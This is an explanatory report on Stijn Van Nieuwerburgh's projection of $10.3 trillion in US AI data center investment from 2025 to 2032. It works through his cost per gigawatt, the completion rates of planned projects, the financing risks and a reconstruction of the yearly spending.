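# Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion projection of US spending on AI infrastructure, 2025–2032

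## The paper and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026 the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) between 2025 and 2032. The total covers the buildings, the power infrastructure that serves them and the computing equipment inside. It averages 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, which by his estimate is a larger share than the railroads or the interstate highways took. Van Nieuwerburgh holds a chair in real estate at Columbia Business School and works in its finance division. His projection comes near the start of a paper that is mostly about who finances the construction and who bears the loss if demand for computing falls short.

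### The paper and its versions

Van Nieuwerburgh set out the figure in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a draft dated 4 September. He wrote it for the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, the economics journal of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The journal's contributors present drafts at a conference before publication, and Van Nieuwerburgh was due to speak on 25 September, the second day of the two-day autumn conference. Reuters and Axios reported the figure the day before, in Schneider's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (2026) and Brown's *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (2026) respectively. On 5 October the National Bureau of Economic Research, a non-profit body that circulates economists' work before journal publication, issued the paper as working paper 35865. Brookings then used the same total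 and percentage to introduce a podcast interview with him, *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

The $10.3 trillion projection comes from the September draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. An earlier draft, dated 20 March, put the total at $8.2 trillion, and he presented the paper that month at a Princeton webinar, Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). An October update of his model came to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). "The Columbia estimate" in the press could refer to any of these totals, so readers should check its date.

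### What the figure counts

The $10.3 trillion projection covers only the United States. Many other figures for AI spending are worldwide or cover particular companies wherever they build, so they aren't directly comparable. The most common are totals for the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud data centers, which in the paper means Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, or capex (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment), rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026. These totals include sites abroad and Amazon's warehouses, but exclude spending by other firms that build data centers in the United States. They still give a sense of scale, since the projection averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year over eight years.

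Most of that money goes to the facility and the IT equipment. The facility is the data center building with its electrical and cooling systems. The IT equipment is the chips, servers, racks, networking and storage inside it. Van Nieuwerburgh adds a smaller item for the extra power infrastructure that a large site requires. The March draft gives substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection as examples, but not power stations. So in accounts of the projection, "power supply" mostly refers to the cost of getting electricity to the site, not the cost of generating it.

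The $10.3 trillion is investment, so it excludes the running costs of data centers (electricity, staff, repairs). *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that it also excludes the stock-market values of AI companies. The period starts in 2025, so builders had already spent part of the total when the paper came out. The total also includes money spent by the end of 2032 on sites that will open later.

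### AI data centers and their power

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. Traditional data centers store files, host websites and run companies' software. An AI data center holds large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, with fast connections between them so that thousands can work on a single job. That job may be training, which means producing a model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips, or inference, which means using the finished model to respond to users. Training can be done almost anywhere with cheap and plentiful electricity, but inference often has to be done closer to the users.

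The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe. A traditional rack often used 5 to 10 kilowatts (kW) of power. Current AI racks use well above 100 kW, and Van Nieuwerburgh's example, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, uses about 142 kW. Nearly all of that becomes heat, about as much as 95 domestic space heaters of 1.5 kW each would produce. Blowing cold air past such a rack no longer cools it enough, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips. They also need heavier wiring and dedicated substations to power the racks. Many existing data centers would need an extensive refit to take them, which is one reason the AI boom has led to so much new construction.

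The industry gives the size of a data center in units of power. Floor area is a poor measure because one cabinet may draw twenty times as much power as the next, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation. Developers also have to secure power from a utility, and the wait for grid capacity, transmission and permits can take several years. Van Nieuwerburgh considers electricity, not land, the binding constraint on new construction in many places.

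A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, or 1,000 kW, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. In this report, capacity means the most electric power a data center can draw at any moment, not the energy it uses over a year. Large AI sites run close to that maximum day and night. Van Nieuwerburgh works with a representative campus of 200 MW, which, running continuously, would use as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 average American households. The 183 GW that he expects to open by 2032 would, running continuously, use as much as about 156 million households, more than there are in the country.

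Not all of the power reaches the computers. Pumps, chillers and fans take some of it, and more disappears as losses when transformers and other equipment convert the current. What is left for the computers is the critical IT capacity. Engineers express the relation between the two as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total site power ÷ critical IT capacity

A site with no power losses and no need for cooling would have a PUE of 1. Van Nieuwerburgh uses 1.2, so his 200 MW campus has 200 ÷ 1.2, or about 166.7 MW, of critical IT capacity. The other 33.3 MW goes to cooling and losses. At 142 kW per rack, the campus can power roughly 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 GPUs at 72 per rack.

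Some developers quote IT capacity and others quote total site power, so the two are easy to confuse. The developer Applied Digital, for example, is taking a stake in a Texas site whose first phase has 50 MW of critical IT capacity, according to EconoTimes. At a PUE of 1.2, that phase would draw 60 MW from the grid, and its cost would be 20% higher per gigawatt of IT capacity than per gigawatt of total site power. Van Nieuwerburgh prices his campus by total site power.

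### The estimate in one line

With those terms in place, the whole projection fits on a line:

share of GDP = (gigawatts built × cost per gigawatt) ÷ number of years ÷ GDP of an average year

For the first two terms, Van Nieuwerburgh uses 183 GW completed by 2032 and about $41 billion per gigawatt. Their product is $7.5 trillion, well short of his $10.3 trillion total, because the line leaves out two parts of his projection. He assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises each year, and some of the $10.3 trillion goes toward a further 118 GW that he expects builders to finish after 2032.

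The last two terms are needed to express the spending as a percentage of GDP. Spread evenly over eight years, $10.3 trillion is $1.29 trillion a year. The percentage uses nominal GDP, the value of a country's yearly output at current prices, which grows with inflation as well as with output. The spending is also in each year's dollars, so dividing it by GDP with inflation removed would exaggerate the share. If $1.29 trillion is 3.63% of an average year's GDP, that GDP is about $35.5 trillion. This is a rough estimate from the two published figures, not a number quoted from the paper, and it ignores changes in spending and GDP over the period.

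EconoTimes describes the $10.3 trillion as Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, meaning the outcome under his main set of assumptions, with higher and lower outcomes possible. He is less guarded in the September draft, where he writes that the pipeline, the stock of projects that developers have announced or begun but not yet opened, "will trigger about $10.3 trillion" of investment. By Schneider's account, he presented the 183 GW as a conservative estimate in a briefing for journalists, compared with about 57 GW in place today.

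### The rest of the paper and the main views

Most of *Financing the AI Buildout* is about how the spending is financed. Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers out of their own cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 their capex exceeds that cash flow for the first time, and they now rely on leases, joint ventures, private lenders and companies set up to own a single project. He examines the financing of Meta's Hyperion data center in detail and argues that such arrangements move risk around the financial system and make it harder to see without reducing it. Earlier work on the subject includes Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements.

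Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is the largest in this debate, but he told reporters, in remarks that Brown quotes, that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply." He expects prices to collapse when that happens, as they do in other real estate cycles. By his arithmetic, the infrastructure would have to bring in about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return. One dispute about the projection is whether AI companies can find that much revenue and whether lenders will wait for it.

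Another question is whether anyone will build the capacity. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, told a conference in August that the demand now facing electric utilities is "not a real number", because data center companies do not intend to build everything they ask for. Daneman (2026) reported the remark in *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints* some weeks before Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft, so it applies to the raw requests, not to his 183 GW, which already allows for cancellations. Bryant (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, also has doubts, citing shortages of equipment and labor and slow permits.

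Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagree. In *Datacenters 2027*, they count 60 GW under construction and expect building to speed up sharply next year. They were responding to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had called their forecast of 43 GW for 2027 too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. Their subject is the worldwide buildout, so neither forecast is a direct check on a projection for the United States.

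## What a gigawatt of AI data center costs

Van Nieuwerburgh derives his estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt from one example, a 200 MW campus for training AI models. He puts the cost of building and equipping it at $8.2 billion, and five such campuses make a gigawatt.

| Part of the campus | 200 MW campus | Per gigawatt | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
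| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

Multiplying by five assumes that a gigawatt costs the same on one huge site as on several smaller ones. The estimate also treats a training campus as typical of everything developers will build, but such a campus is probably among the more expensive kinds of data center, because GPU racks use nearly all of its power. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh applied the campus cost to 200 GW of planned US data centers, without setting any aside for storage or ordinary cloud computing. Capacity for those uses should cost less than $41 billion per gigawatt, because cheaper machines would use some of the power.

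### The IT equipment

Two-thirds of the money goes on equipment, so this is the part of the estimate that matters most. The campus's 166.7 MW of critical IT capacity can power about 1,170 of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, which Van Nieuwerburgh prices at about $4 million each:

1,170 racks × $4 million ≈ $4.7 billion

That leaves about $0.9 billion of the $5.6 billion. Each rack already contains 72 GPUs, the ordinary processors that direct them and the links among them, so the remainder probably pays for data storage and the network that joins the racks. This is an inference from an earlier breakdown in *Data Centers*, the slides for Van Nieuwerburgh's March webinar (2026), which assigned 70% of the equipment budget to GPU servers, 15% to networking, 7% to storage, 5% to racks and their assembly, and 3% to ordinary processors. On that breakdown, networking and storage together come to $1.2 billion.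 Some of the networking is inside the rack, which may explain why the September remainder is smaller.

In March he had reached the same $5.6 billion by another route. He assumed that 70% of the campus's capacity went to GPU-based training, and that equipment for it cost $40 million per MW:

200 MW × 70% × $40 million = $5.6 billion

The March and September totals match by coincidence, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate. The March calculation equips 140 MW at $40 million per MW, while the September one equips more capacity, 166.7 MW, at a lower average price of $33.6 million per MW. At the March price, equipping all 166.7 MW would have cost $6.7 billion, and a gigawatt would have come to about $46 billion. The number of racks also changed considerably. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh described a 200 MW campus as equivalent to roughly two thousand racks of about 100 kW each.

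The agreement is more convincing for the GPUs alone. In the March breakdown, they account for 70% of $40 million per MW, or $28 million. A $4 million rack that uses 142 kW also costs about $28 million per MW, although its price includes a few items that the breakdown lists separately.

The September calculation leaves almost no electricity for other equipment, such as storage systems and network switches, because the 1,170 racks use 166 MW of the 166.7 MW available. If that equipment took a tenth of the available power, the campus could power about 1,060 racks, and the cost per gigawatt would fall by about $2.3 billion. Better cooling would raise the cost, because more of the site's power would reach the computers. At a PUE of 1.1, the owner could install about 110 racks on top of the 1,170 and would spend about $2.2 billion more per gigawatt.

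These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the price of a rack. Each $500,000 increase in that price adds about $2.9 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. Large buyers negotiate their own prices with Nvidia, and some use chips they designed themselves, so $4 million is at best a typical figure.

### The facility

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates the facility's cost by multiplying $11 million per MW by the full 200 MW. If the $11 million applied only to critical IT capacity, the facility would cost $1.8 billion, and a gigawatt would cost about $39 billion.

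Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana provides a check on the $13 billion per gigawatt that the building and power connections cost on the 200 MW campus. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides list Hyperion at 2.06 GW and value the project at $30.4 billion, 90% of it financed by lenders. That sum can't include many chips, since at his prices the equipment for 2.06 GW would cost another $58 billion. Hyperion's building and power connections therefore cost about $14.8 billion per gigawatt. If the 2.06 GW refers to IT capacity, the site would draw about 2.5 GW in total, and the cost would be $12.3 billion per gigawatt. Either way, $13 billion looks reasonable, though one project is weak evidence and the $30.4 billion may include interest during construction.

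The split between building and equipment is harder to confirm. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides also include an August 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that the computing hyperscalers need between 2025 and 2028 would cost $2.9 trillion, with $1.6 trillion for IT equipment and $1.3 trillion for data centers. Equipment is 55% of that total, compared with 68% of the campus's cost. If a finished site had Morgan Stanley's proportions, a $13 billion facility would contain $16 billion of equipment, and the gigawatt would cost $29 billion.

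Timing probably explains some of the difference. Builders have to put up the shell and connect the power before anyone installs chips, so during rapid growth, spending on buildings runs ahead of spending on equipment. The bank's total may also include data centers less densely packed with GPUs than a training campus. Even so, the comparison suggests the equipment share could be lower across the whole industry than on one campus full of the latest racks.

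### The power supply

The $2 billion per gigawatt for power covers getting electricity to the site but not building power plants, which would cost about as much again. The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) reports an analysis that Moody's Ratings published on 14 September. Moody's expects US data centers to need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, at a cost of US$110 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars), or about $2.4 billion per gigawatt. More than 30 GW would run on natural gas. Most of the rest would be solar power and storage, with restarted nuclear plants contributing less than 5%.

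If each gigawatt of data centers needed a gigawatt of new power plants, including the plants would raise the cost per gigawatt by 6%, from $41 billion to about $43.4 billion. Whether they belong in the figure depends on who builds them. If a utility builds a plant, it recovers the cost through its customers' bills, so for the data center that cost is part of the price of electricity, a running cost that the projection excludes.

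A power plant on the data center's own site, however, is part of the investment in the campus. Moody's expects such plants to make up about 30% of the new generation. Averaged over all new capacity, they would add roughly $0.7 billion per gigawatt, less than 2% of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. On-site plants' share could grow if the grid can't keep up with demand. In his slides, he puts the average wait for a grid connection at four years and lists on-site generation as one consequence of delays.

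The omission matters more for electricity customers than for the estimate. Ryan Wobbrock, who led the Moody's report, told Bloomberg that the new plants could add $25 billion to $30 billion a year to US electricity costs. Data centers would pay up to $15 billion of that directly, for the plants on their campuses. State regulators and utilities would decide how to divide the rest.

Moody's total of $110 billion for generation is based on an International Energy Agency forecast that US data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of about 49 GW across old and new sites. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 GW of new capacity alone by 2032, so the total doesn't apply to his buildout, though Moody's cost per gigawatt of generation does.

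### Higher and lower estimates

Other published figures for a gigawatt differ by more than a factor of two. The Reuters commentary *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* (spring 2026) cites $36 billion from analysts at the research firm Bernstein and $60 billion to $80 billion from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Reuters applied both estimates to about 110 GW of planned projects, roughly half in the United States. Those projects would cost about $4 trillion at Bernstein's figure and $6.6 trillion at the low end of Huang's range.

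Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of the cost per gigawatt is close to Bernstein's. Reuters notes that the figures it cites exclude the cost of strengthening utilities and the transmission network, but Van Nieuwerburgh includes some of that cost. Without the $2 billion he allots to power, his estimate would be $39 billion, about 8% above Bernstein's.

Huang's range is much harder to reconcile with the 200 MW campus. With the other costs unchanged, the price of a rack would have to rise from $4 million to about $7.2 million for a gigawatt to cost $60 billion, and to about $10.6 million for it to cost $80 billion. A difference in units wouldn't close the gap, because Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $49 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, still well below the bottom of the range. Huang may be thinking of later and more expensive hardware. Nvidia also benefits when customers plan to spend more, although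 few people are better placed to know what its systems will cost.

Company announcements are less useful as a check, because many don't make clear whether the cost includes the chips. The same commentary mentions a $20 billion project in Mississippi by Elon Musk's xAI, with nearly 2 GW of computing power. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt, which is less than Van Nieuwerburgh allows for the building alone. The $20 billion must therefore exclude most of the equipment or cover only part of the site.

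His October update didn't change the cost. According to EconoTimes, the 200 MW campus still comes to about $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The update's lower total must therefore come from other assumptions. For current Nvidia hardware, $41 billion a gigawatt is plausible and on the cautious side of the published range. It is less reliable as a price for 2030 or 2032, when builders will be installing machines that aren't yet on sale.

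### Cheaper computing and the 4% rise

The $41 billion is the price of a gigawatt in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes it rises 4% a year, to $42.6 billion in 2026 and about $54 billion in 2032. In the March draft, he did not include this increase and multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion to get $8.2 trillion.

In the podcast interview, Aaron Klein, a senior fellow at Brookings, noted that the paper put a 100 MW campus at a little over $4 billion and seemed to hold that cost roughly constant. Computing power has long tended to get much cheaper every few years, a trend known as Moore's law, so Klein asked why a data center should cost as much in 2032 as it does now. The exchange appears in a Chinese transcript by 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

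Van Nieuwerburgh first corrected him about the constant price, then explained that the paper measures data centers in megawatts, not in the number of calculations they can perform. Better chips do more calculations per watt, but developers respond by training larger models, and the public asks those models more questions. The most advanced racks may also keep getting more expensive. He said efficiency and demand pull in opposite directions and cited the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

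He is right about the units. Moore's law doesn't by itself reduce the cost of a gigawatt. If a new rack costs the same as an old one and uses the same power but does twice as many calculations, each calculation costs half as much, but filling a gigawatt with racks costs the same as before.

More expensive racks won't necessarily raise the cost of a gigawatt, because each generation also uses more power per rack, so fewer racks fit into a gigawatt. Spending on racks depends on their price per kilowatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides give 130 to 250 kW or more per rack for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. A 250 kW rack would have to cost about $7 million to match the GB300's price per kilowatt. At $6 million, it would cost 50% more than today's rack, but spending on racks would fall by about 15% per gigawatt.

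The shortage of electricity is a stronger reason to expect rising costs. A company that has secured only 200 MW wants as much computing from it as possible, so it should be willing to pay more per kilowatt for chips that do more with each watt. A supplier with little competition can then charge more for those chips. Van Nieuwerburgh lists monopoly pricing among the risks in his slides, along with bottlenecks in memory, chipmaking equipment and rare earths. Competition could just as well lower costs. If it reduced rack prices by a quarter, a gigawatt would cost about $35 billion, slightly less than Bernstein's estimate.

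His reply to Klein explains why costs might rise, but not why the rate should be 4%. That rate isn't extreme as a general allowance for inflation. According to 许, he uses 3% inflation in one of his GDP calculations, and at that rate costs would rise only about 1% a year faster than other prices. The construction boom may contribute to the increase. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the boom is raising the price of labor, electricity and products that contain chips. But wages and building materials mostly affect the cost of the facility and its power connections. If those costs rose by 4% a year and equipment stayed at $28 billion, a gigawatt would cost about $45 billion in 2032 instead of $54 billion. Most of the assumed increase therefore depends on the prices Nvidia and its competitors charge.

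The Jevons paradox is an argument about how much capacity the world will want, and it has no direct bearing on the price of a gigawatt. Even there it holds only under a condition. Let *e* be the number of calculations per unit of power, and suppose that the price of a calculation falls in proportion as *e* rises. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Then:

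computing demanded ∝ e^ε

power needed = computing demanded ÷ e ∝ e^(ε − 1)

Power use rises with efficiency only if ε is greater than 1. If chips become twice as efficient and ε is 1.5, customers use 2.8 times as much computing and need 41% more power. If ε is 0.5, they use 41% more computing but need 29% less power. Klein took Van Nieuwerburgh to be assuming that the growth in computing roughly cancels the gain in efficiency, which corresponds to an ε of 1. In that case, better chips would not change the demand for gigawatts.

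The evidence he offered in the interview was anecdotal. A data center developer had told him that the line of uses waiting for computing power was 12 miles long. His March slides included the same phrase as part of the "bullish case" that practitioners make. Klein added a story about a bank that put account balances online, expecting to save money on its call center. Customers then checked their balances so often that the total cost went up, even though each check was cheaper.

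Another of the March slides, on which Van Nieuwerburgh describes data center electricity use as flat from 2007 to 2024, is less helpful to the argument. Computing became far cheaper over those years and people used vastly more of it, but if the description is right, the growth in use only roughly offset the gains in efficiency. The same slide shows US consumption growing by 15% a year from 2025 to 2030, so AI would have to differ from earlier computing in some way. It may well differ, because developers have kept finding that larger models and longer computations give better results, and most earlier software had no comparable use for extra computing power.

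Van Nieuwerburgh takes his 183 GW from developers' announced projects, so the projection doesn't directly depend on how demand responds to cheaper computing. But if chips improve faster than customers find uses for them, developers could cancel more of those projects than he allows for.

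## How planned projects become 183 gigawatts and $10.3 trillion

The gigawatt figure comes from lists of individual building projects. For his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh used data from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory. Its researchers combine commercial data sources, such as Baxtel, with datasets on transmission lines and fiber networks. They counted 51 GW of data centers in operation, 36 GW under construction and another 200 GW planned.

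Existing sites cluster in a few places. Loudoun County in northern Virginia has 5.4 GW, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, while the next largest, Maricopa County around Phoenix, has 2.2 GW. About two-thirds of new construction lies outside the traditional markets. Texas has 6.5 GW under way and could overtake northern Virginia as the largest market by 2030. Adding 183 GW in eight years means building about 34 times Loudoun County's current capacity, at an average of about 23 GW a year.

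In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied the 200 GW by the cost per gigawatt without deducting projects that fail, which made his total too high. He also left out the 36 GW already under construction, which would have added about $1.5 trillion.

### Which projects open, and when

By September he was allowing for both failure and delay. EconoTimes reports how much capacity falls into each group, and the total and percentages follow from those figures:

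| Outcome | Capacity | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Opens between 2025 and 2032 | 182.8 GW | 35% |
| Opens after 2032 | 117.2 GW | 22% |
| Never opens | 226.9 GW | 43% |
| Total | 526.9 GW | 100% |

The completion rate, the share of capacity that developers eventually build, is thus about 57%. The September draft has 118 GW in the second row, a difference too small to matter. The first two rows add up to exactly 300 GW. This may be a coincidence, or he may have fixed the eventual size of the buildout at a round number and then worked out the timing. These totals don't show whether he used one failure rate throughout or a lower one for projects already under construction.

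The list of projects had also grown, from 236 GW under construction or planned in the March data to 527 GW in September's. Sites that opened in 2025 and early 2026 explain only a little of the difference, so the rest must come from new announcements, a broader list or both. Other counts are much closer to the March figure. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* put planned capacity at 245 GW in mid-October 2025, and the newsletter Data Center Richness reports that Aurora Energy Research, a power-market consultancy, is tracking 277 GW.

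The longer list mostly offsets the deduction for failed projects. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh counted all of 200 GW, and in September he counted 35% of 527 GW, so the capacity built by 2032 hardly changed. If he had applied the September percentages to the March list, he would have got 82 GW by 2032 and 134 GW in all. A longer list usually needs a lower completion rate because it contains more speculative projects, so whether a 57% completion rate is cautious or generous depends on what the 527 GW includes.

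Historical data give some support for the rate. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* that US developers had abandoned about 33% of data center projects at the planning stage, based on records going back to 2003. Van Nieuwerburgh's rate is more pessimistic than this historical average. If only a third of the 527 GW failed, developers would build about 353 GW.

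Van Nieuwerburgh has reason to use a different rate from the Federal Reserve's, because the older projects were mostly small and today's are much larger. According to Dataconomy, only 10% of existing data centers use more than 50 MW, while the average new one over the next decade will need more than 100 MW and nearly a quarter will exceed 500 MW. The Federal Reserve's rate is also based on the number of projects, whereas his is based on gigawatts, so the failure of one enormous campus affects his much more.

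The developers are less experienced, too. Aurora attributes 145 of its 277 GW to newcomers that have never operated a data center, 51 GW to companies planning to expand to at least ten times their present size, and only 81 GW to operators planning smaller expansions. If the newcomers built nothing and everyone else built everything they plan, the completion rate would be 48%, below Van Nieuwerburgh's 57%. If the established companies instead abandoned a third of their capacity, in line with the historical rate, newcomers would have to build nearly half of theirs to bring the average up to 57%. Van Nieuwerburgh used a different list, but if its mix of developers is similar, his rate looks fairly optimistic.

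Rystad Energy similarly concludes in its *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) that more than half of announced capacity, apparently worldwide, is unlikely to be built by 2035 because of queues for grid connections, long waits for equipment and slow permits. If builders kept opening 23 GW a year after 2032, when Van Nieuwerburgh's projection ends, they would have finished about 48% of the capacity on his list by the end of 2035, leaving just over half unbuilt.

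Van Nieuwerburgh is more cautious about when projects will open than about how many will be completed. In the Federal Reserve data, a project typically starts construction about a year after developers announce it. If building takes another two or three years, most of today's surviving projects would open by about 2030. Yet he expects 39% of the surviving capacity to open after 2032, which implies much longer waits than developers have faced in the past. One likely reason is the average wait for a grid connection, which he puts at four years.

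### From projects to yearly spending

A list of projects with opening dates doesn't show how much builders spend each year. The owner of a data center that opens in 2033 spends money on it in 2031 and 2032, and some of the spending on one that opened in 2025 came before the projection begins. Brandsaas and colleagues address this problem in a study that Van Nieuwerburgh cites in the March draft.

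They start with the projects recorded by Dodge Construction Network, a company whose data the Census Bureau also uses to measure construction. Each record includes the project's stage and its estimated cost, which for data centers usually covers equipment as well as the building. For projects still at the planning stage, they simulate which ones developers will abandon and give the survivors a starting date. They then divide each project's cost evenly over its construction:

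monthly spending = total cost ÷ months from start to completion

Adding up the monthly spending on every project under construction gives total investment for that month.

For example, Meta began building its Hyperion data center in December 2024, and the site is due to open in 2029. If it opens in the middle of that year, construction will take about 54 months, and the rule will spread the project's $30.4 billion over that period at about $560 million a month. A total for 2025 to 2032 would exclude any spending before 2025.

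Real spending is uneven. On very large construction projects that take more than three years, builders typically complete about half the work by value in the first year and 90% by the end of the second, according to Census Bureau estimates. But servers go in last, so Brandsaas and colleagues chose an even spread as a compromise. That probably still puts too much spending in the early years for an AI campus, where equipment accounts for two-thirds of the cost.

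The economists tested the method against the national accounts, the official statistics behind GDP. These have no single category for data centers, so they added spending on data center buildings to the amount by which purchases of computer equipment exceeded their earlier trend. The project records gave a similar total for recent years, which is good evidence that the method can measure investment already under way. Both estimates are approximate, though. The one based on the national accounts omits servers that companies assemble for themselves and may include some equipment unrelated to data centers.

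Using plans recorded by September 2025, Brandsaas and colleagues estimated that investment would triple from about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion at the end of 2025, and reach about $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026 (all at annual rates). Beyond that, their estimates depended heavily on how many new projects developers announced. Investment in 2027 would be about $360 billion if new plans arrived at a quarter of the 2024–2025 pace, and $930 billion if they arrived at twice the 2024–2025 pace.

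That range suggests that any projection to 2032 is uncertain. Existing plans largely determine investment for about a year, but by the end of 2027 it depends mostly on plans that developers had yet to announce when the study appeared. Van Nieuwerburgh bases his total on the current pipeline, so he doesn't have to guess at future announcements. His total therefore leaves out projects announced later, which could offset cancellations beyond those he expects. He also has to predict what will happen to today's projects over a much longer period than the one for which the Federal Reserve economists considered existing plans a sufficient guide.

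### Adding up the $10.3 trillion

The total can be roughly reconstructed from the published assumptions. The calculations below are not Van Nieuwerburgh's own, and his yearly figures may differ. The simplest version prices all of the 183 GW at the cost in 2029, which allows for four years of 4% increases:

183 GW × $41 billion ≈ $7.5 trillion

$7.5 trillion × 1.04⁴ ≈ $8.8 trillion

$10.3 trillion − $8.8 trillion ≈ $1.5 trillion

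The remaining $1.5 trillion would be early spending on the 118 GW that opens after 2032. At the 2032 price of about $54 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for the equivalent of 28 GW, so builders would have done just under a quarter of the work on those sites by the end of 2032.

A short formula shows whether that is reasonable. Suppose that builders open *r* gigawatts a year after 2032 and that each site takes *T* years to build, with even spending. Sites about to open at the end of 2032 are almost fully paid for, those opening *T* years later have barely started, and the average is half finished. Hence:

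work already done on later sites = r × T ÷ 2

At 23 GW a year and two and a half years per site, the result is about 29 GW, almost exactly the amount needed for the total to add up.

The choice of 2029 needs more support. If openings were steady from 2025 to 2032, the midpoint would fall at the end of 2028, and most of the money would go out a year or more before that. A typical spending date near 2029 makes sense only if openings speed up over the period. They would have to speed up anyway, because the industry isn't yet opening close to the 23 GW a year that a steady pace would require.

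In the next table, openings therefore rise by about 4 GW a year, from 9 GW in 2025 to 36 GW in 2032, and stay at 36 GW for the next two years. Construction takes two years, with spending spread evenly. So in any year, builders do a quarter of the work on sites opening that year, half the work on sites opening the next year, and a quarter of the work on sites opening the year after that. "Work done" is the sum of these shares, expressed as the equivalent number of fully built gigawatts.

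| Year | Capacity opened (GW) | Work done (GW) | Cost per GW ($ billion) | Spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 | 13.0 | 41.0 | 533 |
| 2026 | 13 | 17.0 | 42.6 | 725 |
| 2027 | 17 | 21.0 | 44.3 | 931 |
| 2028 | 21 | 25.0 | 46.1 | 1,153 |
| 2029 | 25 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 1,391 |
| 2030 | 29 | 32.8 | 49.9 | 1,634 |
| 2031 | 33 | 35.3 | 51.9 | 1,829 |
| 2032 | 36 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 1,942 |
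| Total | 183 | 209 | | 10,138 |

The result is $10.1 trillion, within 2% of the published total. About $8.2 trillion goes to sites that open by 2032 and $1.9 trillion to later ones. The $8.2 trillion is less than the simple sum of $8.8 trillion, mainly because builders had already done about 10 GW worth of work before 2025. If builders bought all the computing equipment in the last year of construction, the total would fall to about $9.7 trillion, because less of the spending on later sites would occur by the end of 2032.

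So the $10.3 trillion follows from 183 GW, $41 billion, 4% a year and a reasonable allowance for unfinished sites, but the yearly path isn't necessarily realistic. The 13 GW of openings in 2026 is about right, because capacity in operation was 51 GW in the March slides and about 57 GW in Van Nieuwerburgh's September figure, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The $533 billion for 2025, however, is too high. It exceeds the hyperscalers' worldwide spending that year, which on a simple reading was more than $400 billion, and is far above the Federal Reserve economists' estimates for the United States.

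Lower spending in the early years would require higher spending later to reach $10.3 trillion. Under the Federal Reserve study's estimates for 2025 and 2026 and its highest scenario for 2027, investment over those three years would total about $1.4 trillion. That would leave $8.9 trillion for the last five years, or nearly $1.8 trillion a year. In the lowest scenario, the annual figure would be about $1.9 trillion. The Federal Reserve figures are based on plans from September 2025 and probably omit some equipment, so actual spending may already be higher. Even so, most of the $10.3 trillion would be spent in the years for which project data are least informative.

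The October update is harder to reproduce. EconoTimes reports that it raised capacity to 188 GW but cut investment by more than $1 trillion, to nearly $9 trillion. At the 2029 price, 188 GW alone would cost $9.0 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh may have removed most of the early spending on later sites, although earlier purchases or a smaller cost increase could also have lowered the total.

### How much electricity 183 GW would use

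Running continuously for all 8,760 hours of a year, 183 GW of data centers would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), a terawatt-hour being a billion kilowatt-hours:

183 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1,603 TWh

American homes use roughly 1,500 TWh of electricity a year, and the whole country uses a little over 4,000 TWh, according to federal statistics. So the new data centers would use about two-fifths as much electricity as the whole country does now.

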